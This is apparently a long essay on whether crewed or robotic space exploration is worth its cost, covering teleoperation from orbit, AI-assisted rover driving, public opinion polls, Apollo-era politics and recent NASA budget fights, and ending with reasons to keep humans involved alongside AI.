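In 2011 Dan Lester, an astronomer at the University of Texas, and Harley Thronson, a NASA astrophysicist, argued that astronauts could also explore a surface without landing, by steering machines from orbit. They reasoned that an operator can feel present on the surface if the signal delay is short compared with human reaction time, which is around a fifth of a second. Light travels 60,000 km in that time, so allowing for the round trip, the operator can be up to about 30,000 km away.

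A crew orbiting Mars at an altitude of about 17,000 km would match the planet's rotation and stay above the same spot. Signals to and from the surface would take 0.06 seconds each way. A crew in low orbit would have a shorter delay but could contact any one rover for only minutes at a time, unless relay satellites filled the gaps.

Astronauts on the Space Station have tested operating rovers on Earth from orbit. In 2013 they steered a NASA rover in California and had it unroll a mock radio antenna. In 2019 Luca Parmitano drove a European rover in the Netherlands and picked up rocks with a gripper that let him feel resistance. These trials show that people in orbit can do such work, but they don't compare it with the same work done from an office on Earth.

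The proposal removes the need for a lander and a rocket to bring the crew back up. It also answers much of Goldsmith and Rees's objection about contamination, because a crew that never lands leaves no microbes on Mars. But the astronauts would still spend years in weightlessness and radiation, and they would not get to stand on Mars, which many supporters want them to do.

Two findings also weaken the scientific case for operating rovers from orbit. In Yingst's New Mexico trial, the remote geologists lacked time to study their pictures even when the data came quickly, so a shorter delay would have helped them little. Perseverance already drives itself, which leaves a nearby driver less to do. A crew in orbit would be most useful for handling objects. InSight's team spent almost two years pushing at a stuck probe, one exchange of signals at a time. An operator who could feel the soil might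 have learned within an afternoon whether the scoop could help, though the shorter delay would not have improved the arm's grip.

The advantage is smaller on the Moon, because a driver on Earth waits less than three seconds for a reply. Soviet drivers operated a lunar rover with that delay in 1973.

### Forecasts and what happened

Martin Rees has argued for years that every advance in robots and miniature electronics weakens the practical case for sending people. He was right that robots would become more capable. Spirit and Opportunity could steer themselves around obstacles when they landed in 2004, but Perseverance does so for most of its distance. It also picks laser targets and seals samples, which the earlier rovers could not do at landing. JPL has retested Perseverance's motors for 100 km of driving, five times the original plan.

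He was only partly right if he also expected robots to get cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, Perseverance cost two and a half times as much as Spirit and Opportunity together. The savings came from smaller machines. NASA built Ingenuity as a trial with ordinary commercial electronics and hoped for at most five flights, but by its count the helicopter made 72. Ingenuity's partner chip aboard the rover runs more than 20 times as fast as the rover's own radiation-resistant computers, although the damaged memory shows why engineers were wary of it. In 2023 India landed a small rover on the Moon for about $75 million.

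Crawford expected rovers to become too expensive for science budgets, but they have not. The closest case is the robotic return of Martian samples, which Congress declined to keep funding.

The British commission of 2005 was more accurate in predicting that rovers would stay slow. Perseverance averages 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, about a fortieth of the speed the commission wanted for a proper survey. The farthest it has driven in a day is 412 metres, about a thirtieth of the Apollo 17 crew's daily average in their lunar rover.

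Forecasts about autonomy have erred in both directions. The NASA team at Haughton crater expected rovers to follow general instructions by about 2020. Claude's drives came close to that five years late, and the AI that turned the instructions into commands was on Earth. In ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020), Jeremy Frank, who led a planning-software group at NASA, thought that robots exploring on their own were a long way off. He is still right about robots that set their own goals, but Perseverance was getting through most of a day without help within about four years.

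### Whether AI can handle surprises

In the summer of 2026 writers disagreed over how much more of the work machines could take over. In July Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, wrote that AI can't yet steer through the unknown and keep travellers safe. In August Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, argued that AI should do the heavy computation and people should make the final decisions, because models cope badly with unprecedented events and one error could destroy a spacecraft or kill someone. The same month Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, was more hopeful. He argued that satellite fleets are growing too large for human operators, that AI will soon be able to help run them, and that the open question is whether the industry will let it.

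Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different jobs in mind. An operator with thousands of satellites faces mostly familiar problems and can tolerate losing a satellite now and then, but a crew on the way to Mars can't tolerate losing its spacecraft. Both sides could accept AI for the first job and human control for the second. They mainly disagree about how a machine would handle a fault that nobody had planned for.

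Perseverance's driving software stopped when the ground was too featureless or the slope too loose, and people found the way out. On one sandy hill in 2024, they tried driving across the slope and backwards until they reached firmer ground among some rocks. This record seems to favour the sceptics at first, but the software follows fixed rules on a very slow computer, so its failures are weak evidence about a large model like Claude. Human drivers also misjudge the terrain. In 2009, Spirit's experienced drivers took it into a sand trap that it never left.

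There is no record yet of a current AI model handling a surprise on a mission, which would be more relevant evidence. Claude's two drives went largely to plan, and Maimone and colleagues describe no such case. Bethany Theiling, a NASA researcher interviewed for WTOP's *How AI is helping space exploration now*, works on how spacecraft could analyse data and make decisions when they can't reach the ground. She treats this as an unsolved problem.

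Engineers could test on Earth whether an AI model handles rover faults as well as human drivers do. JPL keeps a full-size working copy of Perseverance as well as a simulated one. Its staff could introduce faults into either, give an AI model and a team of drivers the same data, and compare how long each took to find a safe way to recover and how often each made things worse. The faults would have to be new, because engineers have published detailed accounts of Voyager's memory failure and InSight's stuck probe, and a model might solve those by repeating what people did.

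## Opinion polls: what the public supports

Mindell and colleagues argued that only people can explore, as they define the word. That argument matters to a government only if enough of the public wants people to go. Pollsters have asked Americans about this since the early 1960s. Most say they approve of sending astronauts, but far fewer want to give up anything else for it.

### Apollo at the time and in hindsight

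NASA had less public support in the 1960s than many space enthusiasts believe, according to surveys the historian Roger Launius (2003) collected in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. More than half favoured "US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon" only once, in October 1965. A majority thought Apollo worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53 percent did. By April 1970 the figure in a Harris poll was 39 percent, according to an essay on six decades of space polls in *The New Atlantis*.

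Most Americans did not share their government's urgency about beating the Soviet Union. In 1964, 26 percent wanted to "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon, while 66 percent said it was not too important. A year later, when pollsters asked people to pick three top priorities for the government, 4 percent chose reaching the Moon first.

Most of these questions mentioned a price, which probably lowered support. In May 1961 Gallup asked about spending "40 billion dollars", or $225 a person, to put a man on the Moon, and a third said yes. The New Atlantis estimates from the same poll that the programme was twice as popular when the cost was not mentioned, although a 1967 Harris poll found more opponents than supporters even without a price. Launius's figures also vary with the question. In the summer of 1965 a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, a smaller share than the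 range he gives for those who thought it too large.

The share of Americans who thought Apollo had been worth it rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 66 percent in 1994 and 71 percent in 2009. By then the country had already paid for the program, and many respondents had been too young to pay taxes in the 1960s. Approval in hindsight is therefore a poor guide to what voters would have supported beforehand.

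### Liked, but low on the list

The National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014), a chapter of its review of human spaceflight, reports that the public likes NASA but rarely thinks about it. In 2013, 73 percent had a favourable view of the agency. But only 21 percent in 2012 were very interested in space exploration, and about 5 percent were both very interested and well informed. When a national survey asked about 18 areas of public spending, space ranked 16th by the share of people who thought the government spent too little, ahead of only foreign aid and welfare.

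The share of Americans who thought the country spent too much on space fell from 59 percent in 1973 to 24 percent in 2021, when about as many thought it spent too little. NASA's share of the federal budget also shrank a great deal over that period, so there was less to object to. Launius (2017), in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, concluded that a small group of supporters and a small group of opponents have argued over NASA while a larger number accepted things as they were.

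Fewer people have objected to human spaceflight because of its danger than because of its cost. Support for NASA rose after the Challenger accident, and in January 2004, less than a year after the loss of Columbia, 73 percent of poll respondents wanted the United States to keep sending people into space.

### How a price changes the answer

The table pairs questions about crewed flight that did and did not mention money. The figures come from the National Research Council, The New Atlantis and a review of nearly 80 years of polling by CNN's Ariel Edwards-Levy (2026), *Would you go to the moon?*

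| Subject | Without a price | With a price or a cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| New programme to send astronauts to the Moon, 2003 | 53% in favour | 31% in favour of "spending billions of dollars" on it |
| Astronauts to Mars, 1999 | 58% in favour | About 40% in favour of "setting aside money" |
| Return to the Moon, 2019 | 71% in favour | 45% thought an extra $1.6 billion a good use of money |
| Crews or robots, 2003 and 2004 | 52% preferred crews | 38% preferred crews when the question said robots would be more affordable |

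The first row is the best test, because Gallup asked both versions in the same survey. The other rows compare different questions or different polls, so something besides the price may have affected the answers. Still, all four differences are large and go in the same direction.

Who proposes a mission seems to matter less. For its *Space Study* (2004), the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in January of that year about a plan for a Moon base and later flights to Mars. Half heard that "the United States" was considering the plan, and 48 percent of them were in favour and 48 percent against. The other half heard that "the Bush administration" was considering it, and 43 percent were in favour. With about 500 people in each group, the five-point gap could be due to chance.

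Information about cost can also raise support, because Americans greatly overestimate what NASA receives. In 1997 their average guess was 20 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was below 1 percent. In 2004 the consultancy Dittmar Associates told people the real share, and 42 percent then wanted to increase it while 29 percent wanted to cut it. Advocates know this, and a coalition that promotes space exploration paid for the survey in Space Foundation's *Gallup Survey Shows Americans Support New Plan For Space Exploration* (2004), which reports 68 percent support for a plan leading to the Moon and Mars, with a budget expected to stay within 1 percent of federal spending. Pollsters can change the result considerably by describing NASA's budget as "billions of dollars" or as "under 1 percent" of federal spending, though both descriptions are accurate.

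### 69 percent and 18 percent

Dittmar surveyed Americans in 2004, after President Bush announced his Moon and Mars plan. Mindell and colleagues noted that 69 percent of Americans in that survey supported the exploration programme, but that support dropped to 18 percent for human missions to Mars.

The 69 percent endorsed the space programme in general. Space Daily's *Young Adults Largely Disinterested In The Vision For Space Exploration* reported that the 18 percent responded positively to the plans for Mars, which people thought much riskier. A fairer comparison is with the 65 percent who responded positively to the near-term parts of the plan. That gap is still huge, but other pollsters have found many more people willing to accept a Mars mission. CBS polls found 51 percent in favour in 2009 and 76 percent in 2019. In April 2026, YouGov's *Americans' favorite planet other than Earth* reported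 52 percent in favour, 19 percent opposed and the rest unsure. The 18 percent is better read as a measure of excitement about the Mars plans than of willingness to accept a mission.

### Asteroids before astronauts

The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans to rate nine possible jobs for NASA. Funk and Strauss (2018) reported the first results, from a survey about American leadership in space. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reported results from a later survey of more than 10,000 adults. Ipsos (2026) asked a similar question on 3–5 April, while the Artemis II crew were on their way to the Moon.

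| Goal | "Top priority", 2018 | "Top priority", 2023 | "Extremely important", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for asteroids that could hit Earth | 62% | 60% | – |
| Monitoring the climate | 63% | 50% | 44% (with weather and disasters) |
| Basic research on space | 47% | 40% | – |
| Exploring with telescopes and robots | – | – | 25% |
| Searching for life and habitable planets | 31% | 16% | – |
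| Sending astronauts to the Moon | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Sending astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% | 9% |

Crewed missions rank last or nearly last in each of these polls, even when a crew is in flight, but this does not mean the public opposes them. In 2023, 57 percent called a crewed Moon mission a top priority or an important but lower one. When "very" and "somewhat" important responses are also counted, the Ipsos figures are 69 percent for a Moon landing and 59 percent for a Mars landing, compared with 83 percent for telescopes and robots and 90 percent for climate and weather.

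These results give only limited support to the case for robotic exploration. The top-ranked tasks protect Earth and are done by telescopes and satellites. The search for life, the main purpose of the Perseverance rover, scored only a few points above sending astronauts in 2023. Most people seem to care more about asteroids than about Mars, whether humans or robots go there.

Funk and Strauss also asked directly about crews. Although their question first said that astronauts cost considerably more than robots, 58 percent called astronauts essential to the future of the American programme. This is compatible with the 38 percent who preferred crews in 2004 after a similar reminder, because the 2004 question made people choose between crews and robots, while Pew's let them support both. Pew also found only modest differences between generations on most space questions, which weakens the suggestion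 by Mindell and colleagues that young people might be less attached to sending astronauts.

In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 62 percent said the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, and 34 percent said they were not. Asa Stahl of The Planetary Society concluded in *Artemis II hit Taylor Swift levels of fame. Now what?* (2026) that Americans appear more supportive of Artemis than they ever were of Apollo. That may be right, but the Ipsos question included no dollar figure, while the usual Apollo question included $4 billion a year. A question that included Artemis's $105 billion would allow a fairer comparison. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026) found that few voters think the country spends too much on space, but most are content with current spending and hesitate to pay more.

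### Astronauts or events?

Viewing figures are a check on what people tell pollsters, because watching takes some effort. About 18.1 million Americans watched the Artemis II launch on the main television networks, according to TheWrap's *Artemis II Launch Draws Over 18 Million Viewers*, and Stahl puts the splashdown audience at 27 million. Fast Company Middle East reports that 32 million people watched the president's State of the Union address that year and 125.6 million watched the Super Bowl. NASA's own streams peaked at 3.66 million viewers for the launch and 3.84 million for the return.

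NASA says the Artemis II launch beat its earlier streaming records, including those for the uncrewed Artemis I and the James Webb Space Telescope. The crew was probably one reason, but Artemis II also launched at a more convenient time, early on a Wednesday evening, while Artemis I launched at 1:47 a.m. Florida time and the telescope on Christmas Day.

Robotic missions can also draw large audiences. When India's Chandrayaan-3 landed a small rover on the Moon in August 2023, more than eight million people were watching the Indian space agency's YouTube stream at once, over twice the peak on NASA's streams for Artemis II. It was India's first successful Moon landing, after a crash in 2019, and India has four times as many people as the United States. Curiosity's Mars landing drew only about half a million simultaneous viewers on the main internet stream, but it took place in the middle of the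 American night in 2012, when far fewer people watched video online. These figures are not comparable enough to show whether crews or rovers draw more viewers.

The events that drew big audiences all had a short, decisive moment that could go badly wrong, and more is at stake when a crew is aboard. News coverage before the Artemis II splashdown dwelt on the heat shield, and more people watched the return than the launch. Without such a moment, a crew attracts little notice. Astronauts were aboard the Space Station every day of the year before Pew's 2023 survey, yet a third of Americans said they had heard nothing at all about NASA in that time.

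Attention also fades quickly. In 1970 a Philadelphia newspaper found that 70 percent of its readers could not name the first man on the Moon. Views of the Wikipedia page on Artemis II dropped almost immediately after the launch, and Stahl cites a poll in which only about 20 percent of adults had actively followed the mission. The mission did leave some goodwill, since YouGov found that the share with a very favourable view of NASA rose from 30 percent in November 2025 to 37 percent in April.

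Preferences between crews and robots may also shift with events. Several polls between 1989 and 1997 asked whether NASA should concentrate on planetary probes or on crewed programmes such as the Shuttle. More people chose probes until the summer of 1995, when more chose crewed programmes. Launius points out that the Shuttle had just docked with the Russian station Mir for the first time and that the film *Apollo 13* was in cinemas, though he can't show that either caused the change. Robotic missions can also impress the public. In a poll that began days after Opportunity landed in January 2004, Gallup found that 70 percent called the landings of the two Mars rovers a major achievement.

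### Paying for it, and being inspired by it

People can tell a pollster that astronauts are worth the money without giving up anything else. Questions that make them choose between space and other spending come closer to measuring the opportunity cost in the three-part test, and respondents usually prefer the other spending. In the January 2004 Ipsos poll, 42 percent thought space research worthwhile, while 55 percent thought the money would be better spent on programmes at home. But many respondents probably believed NASA's budget was many times its real size, so even this result doesn't show what an informed voter would give up.

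The claim that astronauts inspire young people to become scientists rests mostly on what adults believe. In 2008, 69 percent of Americans agreed that the space programme inspires the young to study science and engineering, though only 21 percent agreed strongly. The question covered the whole programme, including robots. Jan-Henrik Horstmann, who led the European team responsible for the Artemis II service module, told Stahl that he became an engineer because of Apollo footage he saw decades after the flights. His account is believable, but interviews like this leave out people who watched the same footage and chose other careers.

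American universities awarded roughly three times as many doctorates in science and engineering in 1970 as in 1960. Advocates sometimes credit Apollo for the increase, but the government also funded many more fellowships and research posts in those years, largely in response to the first Soviet satellite, and nobody can separate the two effects using the totals.

The National Research Council's best data came from a study that followed a national sample of schoolchildren from 1987. The study covered the Shuttle's return to flight after Challenger, when a crewed launch was again major news. The share of students who were very interested in space exploration was 16 percent in tenth grade, 20 percent in eleventh and 17 percent in twelfth. The survey measured interest, not career choice, and did not distinguish crewed from robotic missions.

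## Political history: prestige and budgets

In the 1960s most Americans saw no urgency in reaching the Moon, yet their government spent about $300 billion in today's money to get there. Its reasons were foreign policy ones, and historians know them unusually well because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped some of his meetings.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit Earth. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy's suggestions included landing an uncrewed rocket on the Moon. James Webb, who ran NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended sending people, because "man, not merely machines" captured the world's imagination. Kennedy put the plan to Congress in May.

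On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met Webb and other officials to discuss whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more, which might have brought the landing forward by several months. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several. Kennedy told him it had to come first. "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race," he said, and finishing second by even six months would be very serious.

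Kennedy complained that the cost was wrecking the budget. The only justification for spending so much so quickly, he said, was the hope of beating the Soviet Union after starting behind. He told Webb he was "not that interested in space", a remark often quoted by itself, but he also said that space research was good and deserved reasonable amounts of money. He objected to spending billions on it in a hurry when the government was spending only $7 million on desalination.

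President Kennedy wanted NASA to speed up whatever the Moon landing needed and let everything else, including weather satellites, wait six or nine months. James Webb, NASA's administrator, warned that he would lose the support of university scientists, who cared more about understanding space than about the landing. Kennedy replied that they weren't the ones paying. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like, so the robots that could find out also deserved the highest priority.

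The tape is better evidence of Kennedy's motives than his speeches are, because he was arguing with a subordinate over money and had no public to impress. But his views changed. In September 1963 he asked Webb why the country should spend "that kind of dough" on the Moon, and worried that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt", according to the John F. Kennedy Library (2011). Two days later he told the United Nations that he wanted a joint expedition with the Soviet Union, The Space Review recounts. He would hardly have offered to share the landing if he had only wanted to win. Perhaps he was looking for a cheaper way to get the same political credit. He died that November, and Johnson kept the race going.

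### Opinion abroad

The U.S. Information Agency, which promoted the United States abroad, had been studying how space flights affected foreign opinion since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Its *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) describes a revolution in how foreigners saw Soviet power. Before Sputnik, few had thought the Soviet Union could soon challenge American science and industry. Foreigners also took success in space as a sign of military strength. By 1959 most saw the two countries as roughly level, and the agency expected only the most spectacular successes to change their minds.

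Frank Shakespeare, director of the United States Information Agency, told President Richard Nixon in July 1969 that an estimated 650 million people had watched the Apollo 11 moonwalk live, 500 million of them outside the United States. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, he described people dancing in the streets of Santiago and Bavarian schoolchildren getting the day off. His enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, because he was reporting good news to the president whose government had just achieved it.

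The U.S. Information Agency interviewed people in Britain, France, India, Japan, the Philippines and Venezuela shortly before the Apollo 11 flight and again in the two weeks after the crew came home. *Effect of the Moon Landing on Opinions in Six Countries* (1969) reported that American standing in science and space had risen considerably. Views of American military strength rose only slightly in Britain, France and Japan, and moderately in Manila. General opinion of the United States improved a good deal in France but hardly at all in Britain, Japan or the Philippines. About half the people surveyed thought the United States should devote more time and money to problems on Earth. In four of the six countries the agency interviewed only city dwellers, so the results are weak evidence of rural opinion there.

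The United States therefore gained mainly a better reputation for science and space from the Moon landing. The U.S. Information Agency's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* (1970) records much less respect for the United States in June 1970 than in late 1969 in Britain, France and West Germany, and somewhat less in Japan. American troops had entered Cambodia that spring, and people whose confidence had fallen gave this or the Vietnam War as the reason most often. The published highlights don't cover space, and the country may well have kept its scientific reputation. But any wider goodwill from the landing did not prevent the loss of respect during an unpopular war.

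Officials also adjusted their publicity for the landing to stress unity and international participation, because audiences abroad reacted badly to talk of American greatness, the historian Teasel Muir-Harmony writes in *Operation Moonglow* (Undark, 2020). Nixon sent the crew on a 38-day tour of 24 countries. Muir-Harmony admits that much of the afterglow has since faded (Kosner, *Operation Moonglow Review*).

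### Why a crew might impress people

Any government can boast, so an expensive and difficult feat that a weaker country couldn't perform gives foreigners better evidence of a country's strength. The feat also has to be visible. Kennedy complained to Webb that nobody believed the United States was ahead, even though it had launched two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union. He mentioned a $125 million scientific instrument at Stanford University that was the best in the world, but his staff had to remind him that it was a particle accelerator.

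A crew makes a spaceflight harder, because the spacecraft must bring everyone home alive, and gives the audience someone to worry about. Webb thought the prestige of crewed flight also helped American diplomacy. He told Kennedy that the president might have been less successful in the Cuban missile crisis, a month earlier, if John Glenn had not orbited Earth. Nobody can test that claim, and Webb was defending his budget when he made it.

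Sputnik, a metal ball 58 cm across that did little more than transmit beeps, is the best evidence that spaceflight doesn't need a crew to bring prestige. It changed opinion of the Soviet Union more than Apollo 11 seems to have changed opinion of the United States. Sputnik was the first satellite and came as a surprise, which may matter more than having people aboard.

The Soviet Union almost provided a direct comparison between the prestige of crewed and robotic missions. Three days before Apollo 11 took off, it launched Luna 15, a robot that was probably meant to bring lunar soil home first. Luna 15 crashed on the Moon while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were still there. Luna 16 succeeded in September 1970, but by then two American crews had returned with rock, so there is no way to know how the world would have reacted if a robot had brought back the first samples.

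Political scientists Musgrave and Nexon argue in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* that leading states that worry about their legitimacy try to dominate activities with great symbolic value, even when they expect little military or economic return. They compare Apollo with the treasure fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. Their argument fits Kennedy's worries in 1962, but in both cases the state spent heavily. A stronger test would include leading states that had the same worries and spent nothing. The theory also leaves open whether such projects impress foreigners.

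### China's programme

China approved its crewed programme in 1992. In October 2003 it launched its first astronaut, Yang Liwei, and became the third country able to send people into orbit on its own. A Chinese astronaut made a spacewalk in 2008, and crews have lived continuously on China's Tiangong space station since 2022. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, so China has had to develop these abilities outside the International Space Station partnership.

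Much of this repeated what Soviet and American crews had done decades earlier, which makes more sense as a bid for recognition as a leading power than as a way to develop new technology. China also uses the station for diplomacy. In 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts and take one to Tiangong, much as the Soviet Union flew cosmonauts from allied countries in the 1970s and 1980s.

However, China's own firsts in space have come from robots. Chang'e 4 made the first landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and Chang'e 6 brought back the first samples from there in 2024. China has also lent Chang'e 5 samples to foreign laboratories, including two at American universities. Robots can therefore also bring a country prestige and partners, at a lower cost.

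Mindell and colleagues noted in 2009 that official statements from Russia and China suggested crewed Moon landings within twenty years. Only China is now close to doing so, and in 2023 it announced plans for a landing before 2030. American leaders call this a race, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes NASA's funding as a way to "win the race against China to the Moon".

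The race is peculiar because Americans won the original one in 1969, and China would still be the second country to land if it lands next. The United States can only show that it can still do what it did in the 1960s, so it has more to lose than to gain. If a Chinese crew lands while Artemis is waiting for a lander or a spacesuit, many people may see this as a sign of American decline, the kind of worry Musgrave and Nexon describe. American politicians add to that risk each time they announce a race. In 2019 the government set NASA a landing target of 2024, which has since slipped to 2028. How much foreign opinion would change is a guess, but the 1969 surveys suggest that views of American science and technology would change more than views of the country as a whole.

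### Does crewed flight bring money for science?

Supporters of crewed flight often argue that it brings in money that also pays for robots and telescopes. Kennedy made a similar argument in the 1962 meeting, that the lunar goal would advance the whole space effort, according to a Kennedy Library announcement that SpaceNews published. But he also insisted that other work could wait, which suggests a narrower benefit. Apollo did pay for robots that scouted the Moon, because the astronauts needed them.

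Missions to other places had no such protection. In 1967 NASA wanted to send a large robotic lander to Mars under the name Voyager, which it later reused for its probes to the outer planets. That August, NASA's centre for human spaceflight in Houston invited companies to study a probe for a crewed flight past Mars. Because members of Congress suspected that the robotic lander was a first step towards an expensive crewed programme, they refused to fund the lander.

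But its replacement, Viking, got most of its money in the early 1970s, while Apollo's budget was shrinking. Viking is still NASA's most expensive Mars project, and it grew without support from a growing crewed programme. This also weakens the opposite claim, that crewed programmes always take money from science.

The Space Shuttle did more obvious harm. NASA launched no probe to another planet between 1978 and 1989. It had planned to launch Galileo, a mission to Jupiter, from the Shuttle in 1982, but Shuttle delays and then the Challenger accident postponed the launch until October 1989. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed to the gap.

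President George W. Bush's 2004 plan for the Moon and Mars, the Vision for Space Exploration, is a clearer test because he never secured enough money for it. Mindell and colleagues found that NASA's budget grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2008, little more than inflation. NASA therefore had to take money from its other work. Scientists complained in SpaceNews that the agency was delaying or cancelling important missions and cutting research grants to pay for the Shuttle, the Space Station and a new crew capsule. They had a stake in the outcome and measured part of the loss against planned programmes, but the flat budget supports their account.

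In 2010 President Barack Obama proposed cancelling the return to the Moon, but Congress, which his own party controlled, objected. According to SpaceNews, the two sides compromised by pursuing crewed flight both near Earth and beyond it, without enough money to do both. The United States gave up the return to the Moon until 2017, but Congress saved the Orion capsule and ordered the large rocket that became the Space Launch System.

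This history suggests that the size of NASA's budget matters more to science than the presence of a crew. NASA's budget grew enough during Apollo to pay for robotic missions too, whereas the 2004 plan had to fit inside a flat budget. Historians can't tell how much Congress would have given NASA if it had never flown people. The money that some critics assume would have gone to science might just as easily have gone to highways or tax cuts.

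Members of the European Space Agency must contribute to its science programme in proportion to their national income, but they can choose whether to pay for human spaceflight. This protects science funding from the cost of astronauts, and the science programme has lasted for decades. But its budget is only around €600 million a year, less than a tenth of what NASA spends on science. NASA's figure includes work such as Earth observation that Europe funds separately, so the difference in spending on comparable work is smaller.

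### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent for fiscal 2026, which began that October. Artemis continued, and NASA also asked for $1 billion to speed up sending astronauts to Mars. Congress largely refused the cuts and ignored the Mars request. The House passed a bipartisan spending package on 8 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 15 January, according to Eos (2026). The package gave science $7.25 billion, a cut of 1.1 percent, and preserved 55 missions that might otherwise have ended, according to Cummings (2026).

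Crewed flight still fared better, because Congress had already passed a separate law in the summer of 2025. According to the Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, the law gives NASA another $10 billion over six years, mostly for human spaceflight.

The White House then proposed similar cuts for fiscal 2027. The table uses figures from Smith (2026), *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, and Cummings's figure for science in 2026. The last column is what remains after subtracting science, so it covers the station, technology, aircraft research and staff as well as Artemis. None of the figures include the $10 billion.

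| Budget | NASA total | Science | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $24.4 billion | $7.25 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, White House request | $18.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee | $24.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate draft | $24.9 billion | $7.43 billion | $17.4 billion |

The White House wanted to cut NASA's science budget by 46 percent and the rest of the agency's by about 13 percent. Members of both parties told NASA's administrator in April that the request was too low. Hal Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, spoke of a "space race" when he criticised it, according to ISS Tracker's *Appropriators reject NASA budget proposal*. The House committee kept NASA's total budget level but cut science by 17 percent, which left about $1.2 billion more for everything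 else. Rivalry with China may have helped to protect NASA's total budget in the House, though not its science funding.

Congress has not settled the matter. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, as Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Meanwhile, NASA's scientists face pressure to do "more, sooner, and for less", as Welch put it in *NASA's Nicola Fox* (2026), an account of an October speech by the agency's head of science.

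### Goals without money, and money without goals

Casey Dreier's June essay, *The consensus problem*, offers an explanation for this pattern. Once a decade, the National Academies bring scientists together to rank the priorities in each main field of space science. Planetary scientists put returning samples from Mars first, and astrophysicists want the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed space telescope. Dreier thinks scientists can agree because they are all trying to understand the same universe, which gives them a way to settle disagreements. Human spaceflight has nothing similar, so the choice between the Moon and Mars is a matter of opinion and changes with presidents.

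Crewed flight has the advantage in funding because NASA and its contractors employ its large workforce in a few places, where politicians have many jobs to defend. Several of the main centres for crewed flight are in Alabama, Florida, Texas and Louisiana, partly because powerful southern Democrats steered Apollo's construction there in the 1960s. Those states now mostly elect Republicans to Congress. NASA's main science centres are in California and Maryland, which lean Democratic, and much of the research money goes out in small grants to universities. Science rarely gets more than a third of NASA's budget, and it is especially vulnerable to cuts when Republicans control both Congress and the White House.

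The argument about jobs fits the record better than the argument about parties. When a Democratic president proposed cancelling the Moon programme in 2010, a Democratic Congress dropped the landing but kept the work on a crew capsule and a large rocket. In November 2026 a Republican-led Senate committee proposed more money for science. Dreier himself notes that the 2025 threat led to unusual support for science in both parties.

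His account of how scientists agree is also a little generous. Facts about nature can't settle whether to study Mars before Uranus. Scientists agree partly because they trust their procedure and have learned to stand by its results, and planners of crewed missions could adopt a similar one. Agreement doesn't always bring money either. Mars sample return was planetary scientists' top priority when Congress declined to keep funding the existing programme.

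Dreier suggests tying science more closely to Artemis, which would give crewed flight steadier goals and give more members of Congress a reason to defend science. Some of this work has begun. The National Academies' *Key Non-Polar Destinations Across the Moon*, written at NASA's request, proposes four sites away from the Moon's poles where astronauts could do valuable research on short visits, including the Aristarchus Plateau and Mons Hadley, a mountain near the Apollo 15 site.

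But Dreier also warns in *Put science back in the driver's seat* that science can't rely on "hitchhiking", because a ride rarely goes exactly where the passenger needs to go. The Senate's draft for 2027, for example, supports bringing back Perseverance's samples but tells NASA to make the mission part of its Moon and Mars programme, as "a proving ground for human exploration". Scientists might get their samples that way, but NASA would have reason to choose the timing and design to suit a future crew, and the mission could lose its funding again if another president lost interest in sending people to Mars.

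## From spaceflight to AI: when keeping people directly involved is justified

Governments have flown crews for science, prestige and jobs at the same time, which has made it hard to tell whether the people aboard were worth their cost. The same difficulty arises wherever a machine can do a job but someone still wants a person involved. AI now raises this question in driving, mathematics and war, and the history of spaceflight helps answer some parts of it more than others.

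### Four reasons for keeping a person in the job

One reason to keep people directly involved is skill, when they do the job better than a machine, as the geologists on site did in the Utah trial. Another is surprise, when a person can solve a problem nobody planned for, as the astronauts did who patched Hubble's torn insulation. Sometimes taking part is itself the point, and a better rover would not satisfy someone who wants people to stand on Mars. The last reason is control, because a person has to be able to check what the machine does, stop it, and answer for the result.

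| Reason | Evidence that would support it | When it stops applying | What spaceflight offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A fair comparison on the same task | When machines catch up | Field trials, expert ratings and publication counts, all rough |
| Surprise | A record of unplanned problems and who solved them | When machines can solve new problems too | Single cases, such as Hubble and Voyager 1 |
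| Taking part | Proof that people want it enough to pay for it | When they stop wanting it | Polls and budgets |
| Control | Signs that the person can notice a mistake, has time to act and will answer for it | Perhaps never | Very little |

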